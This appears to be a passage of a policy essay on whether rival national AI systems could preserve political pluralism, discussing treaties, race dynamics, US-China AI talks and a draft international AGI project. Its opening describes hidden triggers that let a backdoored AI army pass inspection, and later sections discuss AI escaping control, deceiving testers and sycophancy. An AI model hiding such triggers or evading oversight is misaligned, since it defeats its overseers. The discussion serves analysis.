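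Inspection is the weakest part of the plan. An AI system might behave well in every test and badly only when it receives an input that the testers cannot produce. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of the factors of a number too large to factorise. A state that chose the factors itself could plant such a trigger in its own army. Inspectors would not find it by running tests, though they might if they could read the system's goals. The paper suggests that an institution willing to pay for readable AI could probably get it, but this refers to an institution checking its own systems, which has no reason to deceive itself. Rival states would also have to show each other military secrets and prove that they had no hidden machines.

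### Borders that nobody could cross

Powers that did not trust each other to keep treaties could still end up with permanent borders if attack became hopeless. Under defence dominance, holding territory or resources is much easier than taking them. Castles gave defenders this advantage until cannon improved, and trenches did until tanks arrived. MacAskill points out that the advantage might last if defenders still had it once people had invented every important technology, because no new weapon could then take it away. Conquest would then stop causing political change. Nuclear weapons already give their owners some of this protection, but nobody knows whether the last inventions will favour attackers or defenders.

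MacAskill thinks settling space could plausibly give defenders a permanent advantage over attackers. If a star system is very hard to capture, whoever gets it first can keep it for as long as they like, so the rule for initially dividing up star systems matters enormously. Under "finders keepers", the groups that were strongest when settlement began would hold nearly everything, while an auction would favour the richest groups at the time. Even a carefully designed rule would preserve its designers' mistakes. Owners might trade some systems later, but the outcome would still depend heavily on who started with what.

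The division could also happen quickly. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, at close to the speed of light, would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. Each would carry an AGI and robots to build an industrial base on arrival. If only three blocs launched them, and each bloc's AI kept its values, billions of star systems would be divided among three sets of political values.

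### One extension at a time

Rival powers could freeze their values in stages, without planning for permanence at the start. MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" could apply to a group of rivals as well as to a single dominant government. For example, two powers might begin with a ten-year truce and limited inspections, use that time to develop better inspections, and then agree to a longer truce.

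Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain why building stability gradually is easier than making everything permanent at once. The powers would not have to commit all the resources at the beginning, wait for perfect technology or decide immediately which values to preserve. If AGI packed decades of technological change and political upheaval into a few years, leaders might need unusually stable institutions just to get through their own lifetimes, which would give them a reason to begin. Once they had inspectors and a way to enforce agreements, adding more stability might take few extra resources.

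Whether a renewable truce becomes permanent depends on how quickly the risk of collapse falls. Suppose each term lasts twice as long as the one before, and the first ten-year term has a 20 percent chance of collapse. If better technology halves the risk with each new term, the truce has about a 65 percent chance of never collapsing. If the risk stays at 20 percent per term, the truce has about an 11 percent chance of surviving ten terms, or roughly 10,000 years, and will almost certainly collapse eventually. Several powers would probably find it harder to reduce the risk than a single government would, because any of them could refuse to renew the truce.

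### Do standoffs last?

Rivalries between states usually turn into something else, which is a good reason to doubt that several powers could freeze their values side by side. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, but in 1951 they agreed to pool their coal and steel industries with four neighbours, and they now share a currency. A world autocracy could plausibly last, since it could watch everyone and control who took over. But anyone who predicts a permanent standoff has to explain what would keep several rival powers from changing.

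*are competing nation states already in lock in*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out one possible answer without necessarily endorsing it. On this view, competition between states outlasts particular conflicts because a state that stops competing risks conquest and no powerful state will give up its power to an international body. This explains why rivalry might last, but not why values would. Even according to the post, states can change the world's values. Germany kept competing through much of the twentieth century while it went from monarchy to republic to Nazi dictatorship, and then to two states with opposed systems.

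Loyal AI, enforceable treaties and unbeatable defences offer a better answer, because they would remove what ended earlier standoffs. Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that only a world government, strong coordination between several powers, or a strong advantage for defenders seems able to stop competition from pushing the world in directions almost nobody would choose. He presents these as ways for people to keep control of their future, but the last two would also let several powers keep their values fixed without one ruler over them all.

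If neither of those two conditions held, the blocs would probably keep changing. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* raised this objection, asking MacAskill whether immortal powers with conflicting values would fight until something like natural selection determined which prevailed. That seems right for powers that can still conquer or outgrow one another. An ordinary standoff is therefore unlikely to last forever, though a settlement that its members cannot break might.

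European history also supports part of the worry. The rivalry between France and Germany gave way to a union that admits only democracies, so peace came with a narrower range of political systems. Few people regret this. Members can still leave the union, as Britain did in 2020, but countries might be unable to leave a treaty enforced by AI.

### What three fixed orders would keep

Three fixed orders would be better than one in some ways. People in each bloc could see that others live differently, and might be able to move if the treaties let them. The blocs could also trade. If one cared about wilderness and another did not, the first could pay the second to leave some land alone. MacAskill lists the loss of such bargains between moral outlooks as one of the harms of a world dictatorship. Caplan credits foreign examples with softening Soviet rule, but such examples would have much less effect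 on a regime whose officials were machines with fixed goals.

The blocs would also keep any mistakes they shared. If England, the Ottoman Empire and China had frozen their values in 1700, all three would have gone on permitting slavery. They differed greatly in religion and government, but none yet had a powerful movement for abolition. Variety among a few powers preserves the values they already hold but does little to help an idea that nobody powerful has accepted yet.

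How much pluralism survived within each bloc would depend on what it had frozen. A liberal constitution could permanently guarantee elections, opposition parties and a free press, so citizens could still disagree about nearly everything except the constitution. Permanent party rule would allow much less disagreement. If all three blocs were like this, the world would have three official sets of values, and nobody could openly dispute any of them.

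### Does rivalry demand conformity at home?

Governments that fear a foreign enemy often treat disagreement at home as help for that enemy. MacAskill lists purges from the thirteenth century to the twentieth to show how readily rulers entrench their values. He does not connect them to rivalry between states, but foreign threats clearly contributed to some. Elizabeth I of England executed most of her Catholic victims after the pope declared her deposed in 1570, and many during her conflict with Catholic Spain. During Stalin's Great Terror, the police ran separate operations against national minorities they suspected of working for hostile neighbours. The operation against supposed Polish spies alone killed more than 110,000 people.

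Other purges had little to do with foreign enemies. In 1934, Hitler had rivals in his own party murdered to secure his position in Germany. A world government would have similar domestic reasons for repression.

Rivalry can also push a government towards tolerance. In 1952 the US Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to consider racial segregation in light of the struggle with the Soviet Union, because discrimination supplied material for Communist propaganda. The court ruled against segregated schools two years later. In *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000), the historian Mary Dudziak argued that concern for America's image abroad helped bring about such reforms, but also limited them and narrowed the criticism Americans could safely make. Competition with the Soviet Union also harmed people who held suspect opinions, and in the same years the government investigated the loyalty of millions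 of its own employees.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that if loyal AI systems did all the essential work, a dominant institution would have little reason to restrict ideas, because its people could not threaten it whatever they believed. A bloc with rivals would still have a reason to watch its dissidents, who could pass secrets to a foreign power or help it sabotage a data centre. In this respect, people might have more freedom to disagree under a single unchallengeable government than under one with rivals, although their disagreement would have no effect.

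### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China have so far agreed to nothing resembling a treaty enforced by AI. According to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), Trump and Xi decided in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, two years after the last one. They set out the details at a summit in Washington in September. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next meeting in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on preventing and handling crises.

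The governments left most of the details open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that by 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. The White House announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's list still called it AI.

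On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States and China would share methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He added that their interests would not always coincide, and the plan included no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump rejected global regulation of AI the same day (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

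The furthest-reaching announcement came a day later, when Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions only Xi's general call for human control, not an agreement. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government had explained by 28 November how the agreement would work.

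These agreements cover safety and military control, not political values. A warning about a dangerous model does not affect what Chinese or American chatbots tell people about elections, and each country can share testing methods while keeping its own rules on speech. If the talks reduce the risk of war, they may help two different political systems survive. MacAskill warns that a world that first commits only to minimal moral norms could later move to much more thorough lock-in. But neither country has accepted inspection of its military AI, and either could leave the talks at any time.

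The understanding on military decisions could affect values inside each country, depending on which humans it involves. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, a Chinese general, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing and went to prison for it. A rule that kept many officers in the chain of command would leave such refusals possible. But a single ruler who personally approved every order to an army of machines would also satisfy Bessent's wording.

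## Does competition itself wear political differences away?

The fifth condition is that competition doesn't lead rival powers to govern in the same way, which could happen even if they stayed independent and kept their values open to change. Suppose one state lets local people veto new power stations and requires a human judge in every trial. Its neighbour does neither, and grows faster. In time the first state has to drop those rules or accept losing influence. If every power faced this choice, they would all move towards whatever kind of government makes states strongest, even if nobody wanted it.

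### How small differences add up

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, asked whether unrestrained competition would keep producing things that people value. He imagined a future economy of digital minds in which the most efficient workers had given up art, friendship, leisure and perhaps consciousness, because none of these helped them work. Minds that kept such things, which he compared to hobbyists who knit their own cardigans, might be happier but would gradually lose out to the others.

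Bostrom distinguished two ways of losing out. The losers may run out of resources and disappear, or they may survive indefinitely, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the world's wealth keeps shrinking. The second seems more likely for states with nuclear weapons, and a small difference in growth rates is enough to cause it. For example, two states might begin with equal economies, with the slower one growing by 2 percent a year.

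| Years | Slower state's share if its rival grows at 3% | Slower state's share if its rival grows at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 38% | 27% |
| 100 | 27% | 13% |
| 200 | 12% | 2% |

After a century, the slower state's economy is seven times its original size, so its people may see nothing wrong. But they have much less say in what happens in the world. The table assumes steady growth. If growth accelerated as Davidson describes, the gap could open much sooner.

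Gaps in growth seldom last for centuries, because slower countries copy faster ones. They need to copy only whatever makes the others grow faster. If a neighbour grows faster because it builds power stations quickly, a slower state can abolish local vetoes over construction and keep its judges, language and religion. Competition therefore puts the most pressure on the values that slow growth the most, and may not affect the rest.

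A government could try to use taxes and subsidies to protect values that are a disadvantage in competition. Bostrom answered that this only shifts the competition to one between states. A state that pays for the protection falls behind states that don't, and a government that foresees this may abandon the protection before any rival has overtaken it. He concluded that only a "singleton" could control the process, meaning a world order with one decision-making power at the top, such as a world government or a stable alliance of leading powers. Rival national AI systems are supposed to prevent most arrangements of that kind. Bostrom claimed only that nobody has good reason to be confident that competition won't destroy what people value.

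History partly supports the idea that competition wears political differences away. Forethought gives the example of farming, which brought people together in larger groups that favoured hierarchical government, and people probably became more willing to accept hierarchy as a result. Yet thousands of years of competition since then have not left the world with one political system. Habits that use up time and resources have survived too. Bostrom explains dancing, poetry and expensive clothes as hard-to-fake signals of qualities such as fitness and status. He doubts that digital minds would need such displays, since auditors might be able to inspect their qualities directly. He also warns that today's high incomes may not last. They depend on economies growing faster than populations, which has been possible because people reproduce slowly and don't try to have as many children as they could.

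Digital minds could copy themselves in days or less, and continue until each earned barely enough to keep running. Beren Millidge, in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop (2025), traces this worry to Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch", in which such competition eliminates every value that doesn't help its holder spread. A government could ban unlimited copying at home, but it would then have fewer workers than rivals that allowed it.

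### When states stop needing their citizens

Competition between states has often helped ordinary people, because a strong state needed them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens largely because they depend on them for taxes, soldiers and officials. A ruler who wanted a productive economy and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think these incentives helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

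If AI did most of the work, every government could become like those oil states. Rivalry would speed this up, because a country that relied on people for its defence, economic planning or regulation would be at a disadvantage against one that handed more of these to AI. A democracy might keep its elections and a one-party state its party congresses, while AI systems drafted the laws and ran the police in both. Their official doctrines would still differ, but their people would live under much the same kind of government and have little influence over it.

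Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about culture. In the past, customs that badly harmed the people who followed them tended to die out when their communities lost to others. This protection was far from perfect, and it worked only because communities were made of people. If AI systems could sustain and spread an ideology, it might thrive however badly people fared under it.

The paper describes incentives but doesn't estimate how strong they are. Its argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption. If progress stopped while states still needed skilled people, governments that educated them would still have an advantage over their rivals. The pressure to replace people also depends on how much a country loses by keeping them. Human judges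 cost a rich country very little, so it could probably keep them for centuries, whereas keeping a person in charge of air defence might make it lose a war within hours.

Voters could also act while they still had power, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would leave people dependent on a government that no longer depended on them. This is a good objection, but a country that entrenched its citizens' voting rights before its government stopped depending on them would be better placed than one that waited.

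### Can AI serve every set of values equally well?

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that values would mostly stop outcompeting one another if people could cheaply and reliably give AI systems any goal, and if those systems were equally good at gaining money and power whatever their goal. A state devoted to protecting wilderness could then use the same AI engineers, generals and diplomats as a state devoted to conquest, and the two would differ only in how they used the money and power they gained.

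The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025), explains the idea with parents who hire a security guard for their children. The guard does the work, but the parents' values decide what it is for, so gentle parents can hire a tough guard. Today a country's workers and soldiers are mostly its own people, so their values affect how well they work and fight. If AI did the work and fighting instead, how well it was done could stop depending on the people's values.

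AI safety researchers call a version of this the strategy-stealing assumption. Paul Christiano (2019) formulated it in *The strategy-stealing assumption* for a contest between people and AI systems with the wrong goals. Under this assumption, whatever such a system could do to gain influence over the future, a group of people with similar resources could do something equivalent. Christiano meant it as an assumption to use in arguments, and listed ways it could fail.

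The way out depends on solving the alignment problem, which is how to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. The problem is still unsolved, and states in a race may not have time to solve it. The solution would also have to work equally well for all goals. Carlsmith notes that AI may be easier to train to pursue things that are easy to measure, such as clicks. If so, a government that wanted territory or output would have an advantage over one that wanted its citizens to think for themselves.

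Keeping people in charge could also put a country at a disadvantage. In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai argued that an AI system that goes along with its user's mistakes will do worse than one that works out what the user really needs and pursues it. Rivals could exploit those mistakes. Christiano replied that a well-designed system would follow the preferences people would have on reflection, not every short-sighted instruction. That might remove the disadvantage, but a government that insisted on understanding and approving each decision would still be slower.

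Even a perfectly aligned AI system would be at a disadvantage if its values ruled out useful methods. Carlsmith's examples include refusing to lie or steal, having to protect frail human bodies, and rejecting a strategy because it causes suffering. Many political values, such as free speech, fair trials and government by consent, also limit what a state may do to get its way. The reply in *AGI and Lock-in* is therefore more convincing for a national religion or a love of wilderness than for liberal democracy.

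Liberal democracies have competed well so far, but Carlsmith warns against relying on this record as evidence that their limits do them little harm or even help them. The record covers about a hundred years and a small part of the range of possible governments, and all of it comes from a time when states needed educated people.

Competition might also fail to produce a single winner. Carlsmith points out that whether a shark beats a gorilla depends on whether they fight in water or on land. If open societies were better at science, secretive ones at war and large ones at manufacturing, several kinds of state could survive, each where its strengths counted most. Political differences would then last, but only among values that helped states compete in some setting.

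If values stop affecting success, however, as Forethought suggests, differences would survive competition, but competition would no longer change anyone's values either. *AGI and Lock-in* lists this among the conditions under which the world's values might settle without anyone planning it, along with the end of major inventions, human immortality, and cheap and stable alignment. Rival values could therefore survive but become fixed, partly because competition no longer affected them.

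The paper also says that values matter most to a contest when the competitors start out nearly equal, since a coalition that already dominates can stay ahead despite some inefficiency. People who hope rivalry will protect political differences want that near-equality. They need values to affect success too little for one set to win, but they also need leaders and peoples to keep changing their minds. The present world is roughly like that, but nobody has shown that it would stay that way after AGI.

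### Racing and cutting corners

Competition can also push states into choices that all of them regret. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

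A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, and that all n teams have chosen the same safety level s. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to that team, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, so it loses ε/n. The gain equals the loss at s = μ/(en), where teams stop cutting. If that number is above 1, they choose complete safety. Either outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

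Safety therefore falls with more teams and more enmity, and rises with a larger μ, which makes skill matter more. The table uses the model's formulas to show the chance of disaster when μ is 2, with full enmity (e = 1) and half enmity (e = 0.5).

| What each team knows | Two teams, full enmity | Five teams, full enmity | Two teams, half enmity | Five teams, half enmity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
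| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because teams act on it. A team that knows it is weak gambles, and a leader that knows a rival is close cuts safety to stay in front. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everybody's capability than only their own. More teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams gamble then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. With enmity at one half and μ at 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five.

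When the model is applied to states, its most interesting part is enmity, because governments are likely to fear a rival's victory more when the rival's political values are very different from their own. The differences that make rivalry worth preserving would then also make the race more dangerous. A third or fourth frontier power would usually add to the risk. Governments would also be tempted to cut public consultation and court review, which slow a project down just as safety work does.

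The model leaves out a lot about how states compete. It has one race and one winner, whereas a country that comes second in AI by a few months may still be a great power. Teams in the model can't improve their capability by investing, spying or copying. They are all equally hostile to one another, and none prefers a disaster to a rival's victory. They also can't inspect one another or make agreements, though Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging teams. The percentages don't forecast what the United States and China would do, but the effects of enmity and close competition probably apply to states too.

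### Would several systems protect people if AI escaped control?

If such a race ended with AI systems that nobody could control, having several might still help. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein imagine that each new AGI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, people have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will share humanity's values, and people could gain influence through coalitions, as small states do in international politics.

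The argument requires many systems, each with an independent chance of sharing humanity's values. If each has a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one of ten systems shares those values is 65 percent. With two systems, one American and one Chinese, it is only 19 percent. If every developer relied on the same flawed method, all the systems would fail together, and the chance would stay at 10 percent however many there were. American and Chinese developers train their models in such similar ways that their failures are unlikely to be independent. Their failures are also unlikely to be identical, because companies make different choices. The true figure for two systems is therefore probably between 10 and 19 percent.

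One friendly system might also be too weak to help, or friendly to the wrong people. The thought experiment concerns systems that share humanity's values, while a national system might be loyal to one government. If an American system escaped control, it would threaten China too, so a Chinese system that obeyed Beijing would have good reason to contain it but less reason to protect Americans while doing so.

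Several systems must also survive long enough to balance one another. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a contest between the first AGI, which prepares an attack, and the second, which starts later and prepares a defence. The second survives only if its lag plus the time it needs to prepare is shorter than the time the first needs to attack. If the second starts 60 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare, the attack must take more than 63 days. Chinese developers have usually been months behind American ones. In one example from the model, with an expected lag of months and attacks expected to take days, the chance that only one system survives is at least 92 percent.

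The model makes three debatable assumptions: the first system attacks as soon as it can, a completed defence always works, and the two systems can't strike a bargain. In this model, a short lag gives the second system time to defend itself. In the race model, however, if everyone knows how capable the others are, the leader takes the fewest precautions when its nearest rival is close behind. Close competition would therefore make it more likely both that several systems survived and that they were dangerous.

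Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many systems to one, but they warn that people could become civilian casualties if the systems kept fighting. Several AI systems with different goals would also do nothing for political pluralism if none of those goals gave weight to people's interests, because people would have no influence over the many values in the world.

### One AI power or many?

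*Multipolar AI is Underrated* accepts that having many AI powers could spread the means to make biological weapons and launch cyberattacks, and that any of those powers might try to take over at any time. But it argues that one organisation in control of all advanced AI would be a single point of failure. That organisation would probably test its systems less thoroughly than many competitors would, so a deceptive system could fool it more easily. Ruthless people would fight to run it, and rival states might attack before it was fully established. The essay argues that a world of many powers deserves more attention, but does not claim to prove that it is safer.

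Carlsmith doubts that having many powers would be enough. He separates two problems that people often confuse. In an arms race, both sides would rather spend less on weapons, so an agreement can make both better off. He is fairly hopeful that better technology will help rivals reach such agreements. The harder problem is competitors that want growth or power for its own sake, which he calls "locusts". They might burn up a galaxy's resources to reach the next one slightly sooner, and no agreement to slow down would appeal to them.

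He does not think a world of locusts would necessarily be worthless, since its inhabitants would have to be highly intelligent, might well be conscious, and might be very varied. But he thinks it could be bad enough that the best futures would need substantial limits on competition, possibly including limits on military build-ups, the settlement of space and even the values people may give to new minds. Such limits frighten him too, and he compares them to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. They could end in stagnation or tyranny.

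No state today is a locust, a power that wants only to grow, though any state that rewards officials only for increasing its power moves a little in that direction. Ordinary rivals could agree to protect some of the values that competition would otherwise wear away. If a locust refused to join them, they would have to overpower it or stop it from arising, and doing that reliably would take the kind of dominance that rivalry is supposed to prevent.

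## Would a shared project or a pluralistic system protect differences better?

Competition between national AI systems is only one way to preserve political differences. Four questions help compare it with the others: who can change a system's values later, who can refuse them, what happens if somebody breaks an agreement, and whether people who disagree with their own government have any protection. Under national rivalry, each power can change only its own system's values. Other states can refuse those values if they have their own models and chips, though their citizens often can't. If one power breaks an agreement, the others can still defend themselves with their own AI, unless the violator has gained a decisive lead. Dissidents have little protection beyond the hope of using a foreign model or finding refuge abroad.

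The alternatives are to keep several competing developers inside one country, to pool AGI development in a project that several governments control, or to build a range of views into each system.

### Several projects inside one country

Some plans for governing AI would merge AGI development in the United States and its allies into a single project. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson say it is very unclear whether this would be wise, but their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

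If a company secretly made its model loyal to its chief executive, competitors would have the expertise to notice and a reason to expose it, but a merged project would have no Western competitors. Competition also gives companies a strong reason to sell their best models widely and cheaply, while a merged project could keep its best systems for itself. And a president could work much more closely with one project than with five. A government could try to limit these dangers, for example by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that such safeguards would be policies that a government could abandon once the project was powerful.

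Hadshar and Davidson find the other effects harder to judge. Pooling all the West's chips might lengthen its lead over China and leave time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own developers, and it would be hard to pause a project that politicians had justified as a race against China. A single project would have fewer networks for spies to attack, but they would have a stronger motive to attack them. The conclusion also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent. Someone who thought it was 50 percent might accept more concentrated power in return for less racing.

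Competing companies let people refuse a model's values without leaving the country. An American who dislikes Gemini's politics can use Grok instead, and in the Swiss referendum test, the company that made a model predicted its votes better than the country it came from. But China also has several competing developers, and most of their models still avoid Chinese politics or repeat the official line, because the developers all answer to the same regulator. American companies also answer to a single government, and the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. So competition between companies protects people from a company's values much better than from their government's.

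Hadshar and Davidson also suggest a compromise. A central project would do only the pretraining and safety testing, then share near-frontier models with many private companies, which would train them further and sell access. This could preserve much political variety, since companies can change a model's politics cheaply after pretraining. But unless the law guaranteed equal access, the central project could refuse its next model to a company whose politics it disliked.

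### One project run by several governments

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Hadshar, considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. Whoever runs the project decides what values to give the AI. If the AI then improved very quickly, the project's board might control systems that could run the economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone from building a rival. MacAskill and Hadshar think this is likely enough to affect who should build AGI, though they don't predict it. They prefer a coalition of democratic governments to a company or a single state, because the other members could resist if one became authoritarian.

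Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* turns the idea of a shared project into a draft treaty. The treaty is based on Intelsat, which the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations.

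Many national models would fall far below that limit. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, with 32 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, would therefore have needed about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a hundredth of the limit. Members could keep making chatbots with their own political outlook but could not build an independent frontier system.

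Votes in the project would depend on ownership, which the draft divides as follows.

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founding members together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Other members and companies that invest (companies get no votes) | 23% |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone with its 52 percent of the votes. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founding members. These include setting the limits on what values the AI may have, which should prevent it from being loyal to any single country or person. The United States could veto any change to these limits, because everyone else would have only 48 percent of the votes. Any four founders could also block a change, since six must agree.

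This would make it hard for one ruler to rewrite the AI's values, which is an advantage over a purely American project. But it would also make the values hard for anyone else to change. The founding countries have about a tenth of the world's people. Forethought acknowledges that the plan underrepresents most of humanity, but says it may be the best the United States would accept.

The voting shares would be fixed because AGI might let a country increase its population very quickly, perhaps by creating digital citizens. If every person had a vote, a government could take control by creating more people. If every country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. MacAskill and Hadshar admit that fixed shares could eventually become very disproportionate too. They would also preserve today's balance of power,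 even if later generations thought it unfair.

### Whom would the coalition leave out?

MacAskill and Hadshar give two arguments for keeping authoritarian governments from having much formal power. The first is that a coalition can achieve most of the proportional gain in representation without including everyone. Moving from one dictator to a coalition that represents 100 million people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while expanding it to all 8 billion multiplies that number by only 80. The second is that authoritarian rule has less support in the countries most likely to join the project. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join.

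The argument from numbers is a weak defence of political variety, because a hundred million people in rich democracies may disagree about taxes and still share most of their ideas about how to govern. The survey makes this problem worse. If people outside the coalition do think differently about government, leaving them out removes the kind of difference that national rivalry would preserve. Someone who thinks authoritarian ideas are bad may welcome that loss, but then the aim is to protect liberal democracy and only the pluralism that fits within it.

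Countries outside the project could keep "good standing" by not attacking members and not training large models without permission. In return, they would receive some of the profits, access to some models, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that lost good standing would lose all AI-related trade. These benefits give outsiders a reason to accept the project, but outsiders could do little if a dominant coalition broke its promise. The promise would also protect governments more than people, because a project that respected a one-party state's sovereignty would not protect its dissidents from the government.

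The draft has several defences against a member that cheats. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, the leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centres, and each country would hold only part of the encrypted model. Forethought concedes that the United States might reject the shutdown switches, and suggests letting each founder destroy only its own share of the chips instead. Splitting the model also has a weakness, because a data centre needs a usable copy to run it and the host country could try to steal that copy. Enforcing the treaty would count as a major decision, so the United States could veto action against itself.

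The arrangement would be temporary, with a new agreement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This time limit would protect other countries only if they still had something to bargain with when it expired. Intelsat is an encouraging precedent, because the United States began with 61 percent of it and the permanent agreement of 1971 limited any member to 40 percent of the votes. But other countries were learning to build their own satellites, and the Soviet Union set up a separate network that year. Five years after AGI, the American government might have no comparable competitor and no reason to give up its majority.

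No government has proposed anything this ambitious, and the plan's author has become more hesitant about it, partly because AI may speed up its own development less than the plan assumed. The online essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues instead for an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy. Governments are closer to that idea. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Inspections could reduce the dangers of a race while leaving separate national systems in place, so countries would not have to agree on one set of values for all of them.

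### Several views inside one model

A single AI system can also express more than one set of political values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways to do this. Suppose people ask a model whether voting should be compulsory.

- Under Overton pluralism, the model presents every reasonable answer, with the case for each. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
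- Under steerable pluralism, the model faithfully takes whatever perspective a user requests, such as that of a libertarian or a socialist.
- Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a particular population would. If 55 percent of Belgians favour compulsory voting, it says yes in 55 percent of conversations.

These kinds of pluralism can conflict. A distributionally pluralistic model is useful for simulating an opinion poll, but each person who asks a question may hear only one side. A steerable model helps people who already know which view they want to explore, but it may never mention a view they haven't heard of. Overton pluralism therefore matters most for protecting dissent at first, and steerability matters most once someone wants to develop an unpopular argument.

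Current models present the full range of views poorly. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 Americans to answer some of 60 contested questions and rate eight models' answers to them. Participants also voted on one another's statements, and the researchers used these votes to group them by viewpoint. A model's answer covered a viewpoint if the people who held it rated the answer, on average, at least 4 out of 5 for representing their view. The models' average coverage ranged from 35 to 41 percent of viewpoints. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, scored highest even though all the participants were American.

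Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models represented it raised the figure to about 69 percent. This is some of the most direct evidence that people with access to several systems see a wider range of political views. Some of the increase is probably due to chance, because at least one of eight answers is more likely to reach the threshold than a single answer is. The models came from several US companies as well as from China, so the benefit does not depend on national rivalry alone.

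A model that seems neutral can still represent a narrow range of views. A bland centrist answer, for example, may offend nobody but leave out every minority view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores with those from an earlier study of political slant and found that models with wider coverage tended to look more slanted, though with only seven models this could be a coincidence. Requiring "neutral" AI, as the American purchasing order does, will not necessarily produce pluralistic AI.

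Sycophancy also narrows models' answers. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer viewpoints once a user revealed a belief. They may therefore be less likely to present opposing views to the people who most need to hear them.

### What training removes

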